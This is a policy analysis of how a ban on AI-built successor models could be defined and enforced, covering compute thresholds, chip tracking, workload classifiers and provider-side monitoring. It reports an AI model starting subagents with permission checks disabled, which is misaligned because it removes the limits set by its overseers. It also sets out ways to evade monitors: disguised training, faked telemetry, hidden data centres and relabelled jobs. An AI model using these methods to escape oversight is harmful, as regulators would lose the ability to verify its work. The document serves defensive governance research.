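
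In the nuclear case, even the word "prepared" did not make the suppliers' list broad enough. Iraq built much of its secret weapons programme in the 1980s with machine tools and other industrial goods that the list left out. In 1992 the suppliers added a separate list of dual-use goods, with many numerical limits.

### Numbers, and designs that fall just below them

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven governments set up in 1987, has perhaps the best-known numerical limits in export control. Its members normally refuse to export a rocket that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The weight was roughly that of a simple nuclear warhead, so the limit was tied to the danger. But engineers could also design missiles to fall just below the limits. Russia sells an export version of its Iskander missile that reportedly carries 480 kilograms up to 280 kilometres.

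These missile limits belong to an informal arrangement among suppliers, though the lawyer's essay lists them among the successes of nuclear treaties, together with 8 kilograms of plutonium. International inspectors use the plutonium figure as the amount whose disappearance they must be able to detect in time. It is not a legal maximum, and some countries hold tonnes of plutonium under inspection. The successor ban could likewise use a number to set how large a secret project its inspectors must be able to find, without making every smaller project legal.

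Export controls on computer chips show how quickly companies adjust. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that reached both a threshold for processing power and a threshold for how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exchanged 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the threshold. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged only 400 gigabytes a second.

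A year later BIS dropped the limit on data exchange and relied on a chip's processing score, which is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, and on how densely the chip packs that processing power. Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its score was $148 \times 16 = 2{,}368$, just under the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density. The H20 was much slower than Nvidia's best chips for training, but it moved data in and out of memory faster than the H100, which made it good at running finished models. In April 2025 the government required a licence to export it anyway, then said in July that it would grant licences.

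These episodes show that a numerical limit restricts only what it measures. They don't show that the limits failed, because the H20 was worse for training, which was what BIS most wanted to restrict. The Institute for Law & AI uses the term "governance misspecification" for legal rules whose wording doesn't match their purpose, and discusses compute thresholds as one possible case. Some limits are also awkward because technology varies continuously. BIS's criteria for an "advanced" chip include flash memory with 128 or more layers, although a 127-layer chip would be hardly any different.

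The United States came closest to setting such a number for AI models in January 2025, when the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The rule exempted published weights, which foreign buyers could already get for free, and unpublished models less powerful than the best published one. The threshold could therefore rise as open models improved, without anyone rewriting the rule.

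Companies never had to comply. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced its end, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department's explanation that it "would have stifled American innovation". (Lawyers describe the outcome differently. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of non-enforcement.)

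The $10^{26}$ limit on training compute was clear in advance and had a sensible exemption, but it would be a poor definition of a successor. It did not depend on whether people or an AI had built the system, or on how much a better scaffold had improved it. GPT-6.2 Astra used the same weights in both of its ARC-AGI-3 setups, so its training compute would have been the same for both.

A limit set in dollars also loosens as computing gets cheaper. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would generally cover systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Over time, $100 million will buy a larger training run, so larger runs would fall below the bill's threshold.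 The revenue test could also leave out a model that a company never sells and uses only to build other models, which a successor ban would need to cover.

### Published research and encryption

Control lists generally do not cover published knowledge. The Wassenaar list exempts technology "in the public domain", basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application, and Global Affairs Canada uses the same wording in its list. Software is also exempt if anyone can buy it from retail stock and install it without much help.

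Encryption was long the main exception. The Wassenaar exemption for retail software does not extend to it, and until the late 1990s the United States regulated strong encryption as a weapon. Under those rules, the State Department told an engineer, Phil Karn, in 1994 that he could export a book containing the source code of encryption programs but needed a licence to export a disk with the same code. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book in 1995, and volunteers abroad later scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

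Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own encryption program, argued in court that source code is speech. A federal appeals panel agreed with him in 1999 that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing could take place. Another appeals court held that year that the First Amendment protects source code. Neither case settled how far the government may regulate code because of what it does when it runs.

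This history matters to the successor ban mainly where the ban covers training methods. A rule against publishing a training method would invite the same lawsuits, whether a person or an AI had the idea. A rule against running a training programme would be easier to defend in court, because it restricts what someone does with the method.

However, copying export law's exemption for published material would be a serious mistake. The exemption makes sense in export law because licensing cannot protect information that is already public. Under a ban on making successors, a company that had illegally produced a new model could make it lawful by publishing the weights, which anyone could then copy. The exemption should therefore cover ideas and research papers but not weights.

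### The order against two Claude models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department avoided having to write a definition by naming the models it wanted to control. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon then got around some of Fable's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and showed how to exploit one.

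On 12 June, Commerce sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown reports that the letter required a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The requirement took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

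Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious the bypass was. The company found that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

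On 26 June, Commerce allowed selected American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the phrase "no longer required" from the letter. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. It chose to cooperate rather than sue, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, filed a lawsuit on 23 June.

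Lawyers mainly doubted whether using a model is an export, since a user only exchanges text with it and never sees the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that BIS had treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. It also notes that giving a foreigner in the United States a program in machine-readable form does not count as an export, even though a determined engineer might reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could reply that rivals can train their own models on a model's answers, which makes access more like handing over the technology. Mayer Brown adds that a bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

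The letter named the models it covered, so its scope was clear. A successor ban cannot name the models it prohibits because they do not exist yet. Commerce could instead list existing models that must not be used to develop others, but it would need to add to the list with almost every release.

The letter's other condition, nationality, was also clear in law, but it failed in practice because the company could not check it. The same could happen if a law forbade AI providers from letting their models work on successors. A provider that could not distinguish that work from other programming might block all requests to train a model, including those from hospitals that want to detect tumours. A workable clause should depend on facts that whoever must obey it can find out at the time.

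As a more orderly alternative, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could add an entry to its temporary category for new technologies, with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. Companies would then have a published rule to consult, but BIS would have to write the definition that the letter left out.

### A clause for the successor ban

The following clause borrows from these rules. It controls the system that makes agents, adds "prepared" to "specially designed", sets a numerical threshold, and lists releases from control. It also uses the combined test (changed weights or control logic, persistence, and independent operation) and requires a research director to sign the certificate.

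> 1. No person may, without a licence, run an AI system specially designed or prepared to develop AI agents, if the system's work
>    (a) changes a model's weights or rewrites an agent's control logic;
>    (b) results in an agent, or a model that anyone could readily turn into one, that persists and can run without its maker; and
>    (c) uses more than $10^{21}$ FLOP, counting both the system's own operation and any training.
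> 2. Anyone who runs an AI agent must take reasonable precautions to stop it from doing such work unasked.
> 3. Paragraph 1 does not apply to
>    (a) repairs that do not improve the agent's score on the regulator's published tests;
>    (b) ideas and research papers; or
>    (c) work for which a named person can explain and defend the methods, and has certified this before the result runs outside a test environment.
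> 4. If one project builds on the results of another, the two count as a single project under paragraph 1(c).

The clause settles who the maker is by placing the duty on whoever runs the system, much as export law places it on the exporter. The duty falls on a person or organisation because an AI cannot apply for a licence or go to prison. The table shows how the clause would treat the seven test cases and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

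| Case | Does paragraph 1 apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent starts subagents | No | No weights or control logic change |
| An AI writes a new agent's prompt and tool list | No | No weights or control logic change |
| An AI makes one edit to its own scaffold | No | About $10^{17}$ FLOP |
| The Darwin Gödel Machine makes 80 rounds of edits | Unclear | Between $3 \times 10^{20}$ and $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP |
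| An AI fine-tunes a small open model to act autonomously | No | About $10^{19}$ FLOP |
| An AI makes training data for a run that people manage | Probably not | People change the weights |
| An AI invents a training method | No | The clause exempts ideas |
| An AI runs a frontier developer's whole programme | Yes, without a licence or a certificate | Far above the limit |

The range for the Darwin Gödel Machine comes from its cost. Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so $22,000 bought between 1.5 and 7.3 billion tokens. If the model has 100 billion weights, each token takes about $2 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP. The number of weights is not public, so the researchers could not have worked out whether they needed a licence. The clause would be clearer for anyone who rents a model if its threshold were set in tokens or dollars, although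 the dollar figure would need regular updating.

The clause's most doubtful omission is small fine-tuning jobs, because the resulting system could work unsupervised for days. A limit of $10^{18}$ FLOP would cover these jobs, but it would also cover student projects that take an hour on one chip. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading open models took less than about $10^{21}$ FLOP to develop, so the clause would also miss a good deal of important research.

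Paragraph 4 stops a company from dividing a large project into many small ones. But almost everything a frontier developer does builds on its earlier results, so its total would always exceed the limit, however small the new project. The same could be true of a student who starts from a downloaded model, because training that model took far more than $10^{21}$ FLOP. To avoid this, the drafter would have to count only work by the same organization, and then add a rule to stop companies from dividing the work among subsidiaries.

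A company could most easily evade the clause through the training data. It could have an AI choose the method, write the code and produce all the data, then have an engineer start each training run and argue that a person had changed the weights. The drafter could add "or directs a change to" before "a model's weights", but then an AI that recommends a training method to a researcher might count as directing a change. The certificate would exempt most ordinary collaboration of this kind, provided the researcher understood the recommendation.

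Paragraph 2 covers an agent that starts a training run nobody asked for. Without this paragraph, the clause would miss the case that worries people most, because nobody would have designed or prepared the agent for that work. "Reasonable precautions" is vague, but courts apply similar standards to factories and hospitals, and a regulator could publish examples.

A regulator would also have to revise the clause often. BIS took a year to close the gap that had allowed sales of the A800, and Wassenaar took four years to rewrite the intrusion-software entry. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its AI research Claude leads changed greatly in six months. The regulator would therefore need the power to change the limit and the releases by publishing a notice, without waiting for a legislature. Because the rule might then change while developers were partway through a project, the notice should give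 projects already under way some time to comply.

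## Can monitoring of computing power reveal violations?

The draft clause for a successor ban would require a licence only for work that uses more than $10^{21}$ FLOP. To enforce that limit, an inspector would need to find out how much computing power a developer had used and for what. Ideas and code leave little to inspect, but code has to run on chips, which somebody has to buy, house, power and cool.

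Few companies can make the best chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. According to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Frontier developers also depend heavily on computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that computing makes up a large fraction of their costs, and that spending more on it has reliably produced more capable models.

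The United States acted on this reasoning in October 2023, when an executive order made developers report any training run above $10^{26}$ FLOP. The order lasted until January 2025 and relied on developers to report honestly. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that such rules are workable only if regulators can tell when training happens.

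*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspector's job into four checks: that a developer did the work it declared, that the rules allowed this work, that the known data centres did nothing else, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A cheater will look for the weakest check, so the system is only about as strong as that one.

Their methods are for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful FLOP a second when training a model, some 40% of its theoretical maximum. Two thousand H100s would do about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in two months, or 4,000 times the limit in the draft clause.

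### Finding the chips

A regulator could start by recording each chip's serial number and buyer at the factory, but the record becomes unreliable once buyers resell. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through university purchases and middlemen in Southeast Asia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said there was no evidence that this was happening. In *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, Gioino (2026) reports that after 11 hours of questioning in Congress, Huang admitted that some chips had ended up in China and said the company had not known.

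Location checks could catch some of this. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. If a company claims that its chips are in Singapore but they are in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the exchange with a server in Singapore would take at least 17 milliseconds. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a fast enough reply rules out the chip being farther away than its owner claims. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so faking a nearby location would require extracting the key and putting it in a device near the server. A slow reply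 is much weaker evidence, because ordinary network traffic also causes delays.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) judges that this method, backed by physical inspections, is the most robust and feasible way to verify where chips are. It would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but CSET thinks its shortcomings have received too little attention.

Chip companies have argued about whether checking the location of chips is feasible. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require such checks, and in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker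 Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would be of limited help to a successor ban. Its location requirement applies to chips for export, but most AI chips are in American data centres. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't reveal what it is doing.

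### Telling training from inference

Training leaves a physical trace because it involves steps that inference does not. In both, the chip runs data forward through the model. In training, it then works backward to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and updates the weights. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw briefly drops.

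Rahman and Tajdari looked for these patterns in readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models and trained a classifier to recognize training. It was right 98.2% of the time, caught 98.9% of the training runs and raised false alarms on 3.06% of the others.

Those false alarms would matter if an inspector checked many chips. Suppose the inspector checked 100,000 chips, of which 100 were secretly training a model. At these rates, the classifier would flag 99 of the 100 but also about 3,060 of the others, so only 3% of its alarms would be real. The inspector could set it to raise fewer alarms, but it would then miss more training.

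Accuracy also fell when Rahman and Tajdari disguised the training. Over five rounds they improved the disguises and the classifier in turn, ending with 20 families of disguise. When they tested the classifier on a family it had not seen, it caught at least 90% of the runs in 15 of the 20 families, but only 43% in the hardest. A more basic weakness is that the operator's own software collects the readings, so an operator could fake them unless the chips had tamper-resistant parts.

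In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that weakness by clamping a current sensor around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. It caught at least 99% of training under three of the four disguises they tried. Under the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for the weight update raised that to at least 98%.

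The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. A cheater would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours to do the same work, which would make the project more expensive and perhaps easier to find by other means.

A third method starts from what the operator says the chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded an H200 while it was idle or doing permitted inference, then flagged any later activity that looked different. This requires no examples of cheating. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If every chip in a 10,000-chip data centre did the same, inspectors would get about 27,000 false alarms a day. (One alarm is very little evidence for a rate, and inspectors could combine signals from neighbouring chips.)

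If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is making the recordings, the monitor may treat training as normal and later miss it without any warning. An inspector can check for this by running some known training to see whether the alarm goes off, but Kimpson found that this test does not expose every corrupted recording. The experiment used one chip and a very small model, and it did not include an operator who adjusted the disguise in response to the monitor.

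Even a perfect classifier would not provide most of the information needed to verify a successor ban. It could show that a chip was training a model, but not whether an engineer or an AI had designed the run. If an AI rewrote its own scaffold, the classifier would label this as inference, just as it would ordinary chatbot use.

### Checking declared work

Inspectors could learn more by asking the developer for a full account and testing parts of it. The account would include the code, the data, the logs of each job and copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

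Suppose a developer saves the weights 10,000 times during a run. An inspector picks random intervals between saves, loads the weights from the start of each, and repeats that stretch of training on computers that both sides trust. If the resulting weights match the saved ones, apart from small rounding differences, the developer probably did that stretch as declared. If 1% of the intervals were false, checking 300 of them would expose at least one about 95% of the time. The checks would use 3% of the original computing, or $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP. To protect the developer's secrets, the trusted computers could take in the weights and data but output only a short result, such as pass or fail. One serious gap, according to Baker and colleagues, is that nobody yet has good tests for code and data that a cheater has designed to survive a partial re-run.

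A matching re-run shows that the declared work happened, but the developer may have done other work too. Inspectors therefore have to compare the declared total with what the chips could have done. Ten thousand H100s can do about $10^{25}$ FLOP in 30 days. If the declared jobs add up to $9 \times 10^{24}$, inspectors need an explanation for the remaining $10^{24}$. Idle time, broken chips and restarted jobs may account for most of it. But even a 1% error in the total could hide a hundred experiments of $10^{21}$ FLOP each.

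Power meters can't yet make the account that precise. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computing could be consistent with a given power reading. The energy per operation depends on things the data centre's operator controls, such as the number format and the chip's voltage, so the same reading can correspond to very different amounts of work. On Nvidia's A100 chips, the hidden computing could reach 116% of the declared capacity in the worst case. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, the figure fell to 5.9% at best. In the data centre with 10,000 H100s, 5.9% of a month's capacity would be about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, enough for 600 of the small experiments.

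Chips that kept signed records of their computations might eventually reduce the gaps in monitoring. But Baker and colleagues expect existing versions of the necessary security features to be hackable, and replacing insecure chips would be expensive.

For a successor ban, the developer would also have to declare who chose the method and who started each job. Re-running a job cannot verify these claims, because code produces the same weights whether Claude or an engineer wrote it.

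### How little computing a discovery takes

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides evidence that the draft clause would miss much important research. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek had used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the computing used in the experiments that first introduced each one. About half took less computing than the roughly $10^{21}$ FLOP used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. About half also took no more hardware than the equivalent of eight H100s.

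Eight H100s could do $10^{21}$ FLOP in less than four days:

$$\frac{10^{21}}{8 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 310{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 3.6 \text{ days}$$

That total is 100,000 times below a $10^{26}$ FLOP threshold. Some important discoveries took far less computation. The experiments behind the Transformer, the 2017 design that nearly all large language models build on, used about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. Eight H100 chips could now repeat them in three and a half hours.

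Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no FLOP, because they only made an existing calculation more efficient, which could be shown without a full training run. They could still need a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for dividing training among many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s. A limit on total FLOP would miss it, but a limit on the number of chips in one place might catch it.

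These figures leave out failed experiments that the researchers did not publish, so the discoveries took more computing power than the papers show. But the researchers had plenty of it and might have made the same discoveries with less. Barnett also covers only innovations in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and only those used in two open models. OpenAI and Anthropic may do their research differently.

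The best reply is that small experiments often aren't enough. Scher, also at MIRI, cites practitioners who say that many ideas work well in small experiments and then fail in large ones. The benefits of several of the most important innovations also depend on scale. A developer that wants to know whether an idea will improve a frontier model therefore has to test it at a scale that inspectors can detect. Among innovations that used a significant amount of computing power, the amount also grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Barnett estimates that if this growth continued until 2028, the median innovation in this group would take $10^{24}$ FLOP, and the median hardware would be about 1,000 H100s.

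Scher suggests using this need for scale by having inspectors review the code of every large training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A covert laboratory might discover a method on eight chips, but using it in a large declared run would reveal it. Under a successor ban, the inspectors could then ask where the method came from and who could explain it.

I find the argument that developers need scale strong for frontier models but weak for small agents. A method for turning a small open model into an agent that works unsupervised only has to succeed in that model, so nobody has to test it on thousands of chips.

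### What inspectors would see of the seven acts

The seven test cases range from about $10^{14}$ FLOP to more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The table converts the earlier estimates into time on eight H100s. The times are rough, partly because inference usually uses a chip less efficiently than training does.

| Act by an AI | Rough computing | Time on eight H100s | What chip monitoring could show |
|---|---|---|---|
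| Writes a new agent's prompt and tool list | $10^{14}$ FLOP | 0.03 seconds | Inference |
| Makes one edit to its own scaffold | $10^{17}$ FLOP | Half a minute | Inference |
| Starts subagents for a job | $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP | A minute | Inference |
| Fine-tunes a small open model to act autonomously | $10^{19}$ FLOP | 52 minutes | A short training job |
| Makes a billion tokens of training data | $2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP | 17 hours | Inference, and later a training run that people manage |
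| Invents a training method | Often below $10^{21}$ FLOP | Up to 3.6 days | Small training jobs, like much other research |
| Runs a frontier developer's whole programme | Above $10^{25}$ FLOP | More than 99 years | A very large training run |

Only the whole programme would use enough computing power to stand out. Monitoring could also reveal the fine-tuning job if it ran on monitored chips, but it would be among a great many short training jobs run by a cloud company's customers, nearly all of them legal. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds of edits would take 1 to 5.5 days on eight H100s and would look like inference throughout.

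Somebody would have to read what the model wrote to tell whether an agent is building another agent or fixing a login bug. The company that provides the model is better placed to do this.

### Measuring a share of computing power

The proposed Californian cap on the share of computing that goes to recursive self-improvement would avoid part of this problem, because it applies to known companies with known chips. The company would have to work out

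$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{chip-hours spent on recursive self-improvement}}{\text{all chip-hours}}$$

Large clusters already use a scheduler, software that assigns chips to jobs and records who submitted each one, how many chips it used and for how long. If agents had their own accounts, the scheduler's log would also show which jobs an agent had submitted. Inspectors could compare the total chip use in the log with power readings and the number of chips in the building.

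A cap on the share of computing power used for AI-run development is hard to check because the share depends on what is counted. Suppose the cap is 20% and a company has 100,000 chips, all in use for the whole month. It uses 57,000 to serve customers, 3,000 to run its own research agents, 15,000 for experiments and 25,000 to train its next model. The agents designed and started the experiments on 12,000 of the 15,000 chips, and they found the method used to train the next model. If only the agents' experiments count, the share is 12% of all chips. If the chips running the agents and training the next model also count, and the total excludes chips serving customers, the share is 93%.

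| What counts as recursive self-improvement | Share of all 100,000 chips | Share of the 43,000 chips used for development |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments that agents designed and started | 12% | 28% |
| Those experiments and the agents' own inference | 15% | 35% |
| All of that and the training run that uses their method | 40% | 93% |

The company could also change the result without changing its research. It could have an engineer submit the agents' jobs, or describe an experiment as safety work or product improvement. It could rent chips through a subsidiary, if the law counted only the parent's. If the cap applied to all its chips, it could run pointless inference on idle ones to increase the total. Auditors could catch some of this by choosing jobs at random and asking for the code, the instructions and the person responsible. They would still have to judge experiments that serve both safety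 and capabilities.

A cap on the share of computing power used for AI research might still allow many small experiments. With 20% of 100,000 H100s, a company could do about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP a month, enough for 20,000 experiments of $10^{21}$ FLOP each. A 1% cap would still allow a thousand a month. The cap would mainly limit large tests, and whether that would slow AI research much depends on how much the research needs them. Scher notes that studies of automated AI research disagree on this. If the median innovation takes $10^{24}$ FLOP by 2028, the same 20% would be enough for only about 20 a month, and the cap would be much more restrictive than it looks today.

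### Hidden data centres and the cost of delay

All these checks assume that inspectors know where the chips are. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying limits on AI research, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. Such a cluster fits in one server that draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would need about 150 megawatts, and its power lines and cooling equipment would be visible from space.

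A secret project need not be that large to matter. A thousand H100s would draw around 1.5 megawatts, little enough for an ordinary industrial building. In 29 days they could do $10^{24}$ FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft treaty would prohibit a training run.

Today a secret project also needs skilled people, who may reveal it. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have the relevant expertise. AI systems that could do the research themselves would remove the need for these people, leaving only the chips to detect. In experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering but produced poor research, so AI systems may not be able to replace these people yet.

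In *The Closing Window* (MIRI, August 2026), Barnett argues that governments are losing the ability to restrain AI development and may not notice when they have lost it. Chips are spreading to more countries and buyers. Researchers are improving methods for training one model across many separate sites, each of which might be too small to monitor. The computing needed for a given level of ability also falls every year, by a factor estimated at between 3 and 60. If a model takes $10^{26}$ FLOP to train now, an equally capable one would take $10^{21}$ after ten and a half years at the lower rate, or in under three years at the higher one. Neither rate will necessarily continue for that long, but the wide range makes it very uncertain how long a compute threshold would remain useful.

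Barnett worries most about what happens after someone trains a model that can automate AI research. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Inspectors would then have to monitor small clusters running inference, which is much harder than monitoring a few very large clusters used for training.

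MIRI campaigns for such restrictions, and its argument that governments must act before an unknown deadline is hard to test. Some trends also favour inspectors. Barnett's own 2025 figures suggest that finding the next improvement to a frontier model takes more computing power each year, even as matching an old model takes less. The most advanced successors could therefore remain visible for some time, while weaker ones that can still work alone become impossible to track.

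Barnett recommends preparing now by recording where existing chips are, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated and funding better monitoring devices. None of these steps would prohibit research. Governments could also limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent chips from large cloud companies instead. That would close off the university purchases that C4ADS identified as a smuggling route, but it would also make honest universities dependent on a few companies for their computing.

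## Can AI providers detect violations in how their models are used?

Most people use the strongest AI models through a provider, a company that runs the model on its own chips and exchanges text with the customer. The provider can read that text, which chip monitoring does not reveal.

### What passes through the provider's computers

Suppose a customer asks a coding agent to turn a small open model into an agent that can work unsupervised for days. The coding agent's scaffold runs on the customer's computer, while its model runs on the provider's. The provider receives the prompts, the tool calls (the model's requests to open a file or run a command, for example), the reported results and everything else the model writes, along with account details such as a company name, a payment card and an internet address. Automated checks can cover all the text. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude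 switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks on its Fable models also review files, memory and web search results that the user never typed.

The provider sees the script and perhaps the command that starts the training, but not the training itself, because the weights change on a chip that the customer owns or rents elsewhere. The provider must also rely on what the customer's software reports about each command. Some tools, such as web search, can run on the provider's own machines, where it can observe them directly.

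Subagents are the easiest of the seven test cases to spot, because each one generates further requests to the model. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the company's own use caught very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 started subagents with permission checks disabled. Training data written by the model is harder to identify. All of it passes through the provider's computers, but a billion tokens of solved mathematics problems could be for a textbook company or for a training run.

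These records are also some of the best evidence of how much people contributed, which re-running a training job cannot show. Conitzer's experiment would appear as one human message followed by a long series of tool calls, while a project in which an engineer questioned each choice would have human messages throughout. But the records leave out whatever the engineer worked out on paper or discussed with colleagues, so they would understate the human share of some projects.

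The records may also be deleted too soon. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, and then deletes it in almost all cases. A development programme can run for months, so an investigator who started at the end would need records kept for longer. Those records would also contain private information from every law firm and hospital that used the model.

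### How a classifier screens the traffic

People cannot read all of this, so providers use classifiers, AI models that estimate whether an exchange belongs to a forbidden category. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained it on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. The classifier first checks the prompt, then checks the prompt and answer together while the main model is still generating the answer, so it can stop the answer partway through.

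Running a large classifier on every exchange is expensive. The system therefore begins with a cheap test, called a linear probe, that reuses numbers the main model has already calculated. At each token $t$, these internal numbers form a list $\psi_t$, and the probe computes

$$p_t = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t + b)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are numbers set by training, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. During training, the system averages the totals over several consecutive tokens, so one alarming word has little effect. Only suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier.

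In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. It also used less than a fortieth of the computation a single large classifier had needed. Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking it, and none found a general method of getting detailed answers to all eight test questions. These results are impressive, but they concern a subject that few customers have any reason to discuss in detail.

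AI research looks like ordinary programming because most of it is. A hospital that trains a model to find tumours uses the same basic training loop as a company that trains an agent. A script that fine-tunes an open model to write polite letters and one that fine-tunes it to act autonomously may differ only in the data they load.

A classifier can probably learn to recognize text about training a large language model. It has much less to go on in deciding whether the training needs a licence, because some conditions in the draft clause, such as the project's total computing and whether a named person can defend the methods, do not appear in the text. The provider would have to find out another way whether a licence is needed.

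### A thousand violations among 100 million sessions

As with chip monitoring, most alarms would be false if violations were rare. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose customers hold 100 million sessions a day with a provider's models, and 1,000 of these break the ban. A classifier catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. It then raises 900 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones:

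$$\frac{900}{900 + 99{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If each alarm took a person ten minutes to check, the provider would need about 2,100 reviewers working eight hours every day. For half of the alarms to be real, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 111,000 innocent sessions.

A second check would help. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real violations that reach it and wrongly keeps 1% of the false alarms.

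| Illustrative day | Violations | Other sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 1,000 | 99,999,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 900 | About 100,000 |
| Still flagged after the second check | 810 | About 1,000 |

After the second check, 45% of the alarms are real, and about 38 people could review them. These figures assume that the two checks make different mistakes. If both misclassify tumour detection as language-model research, the hospital will remain on the list.

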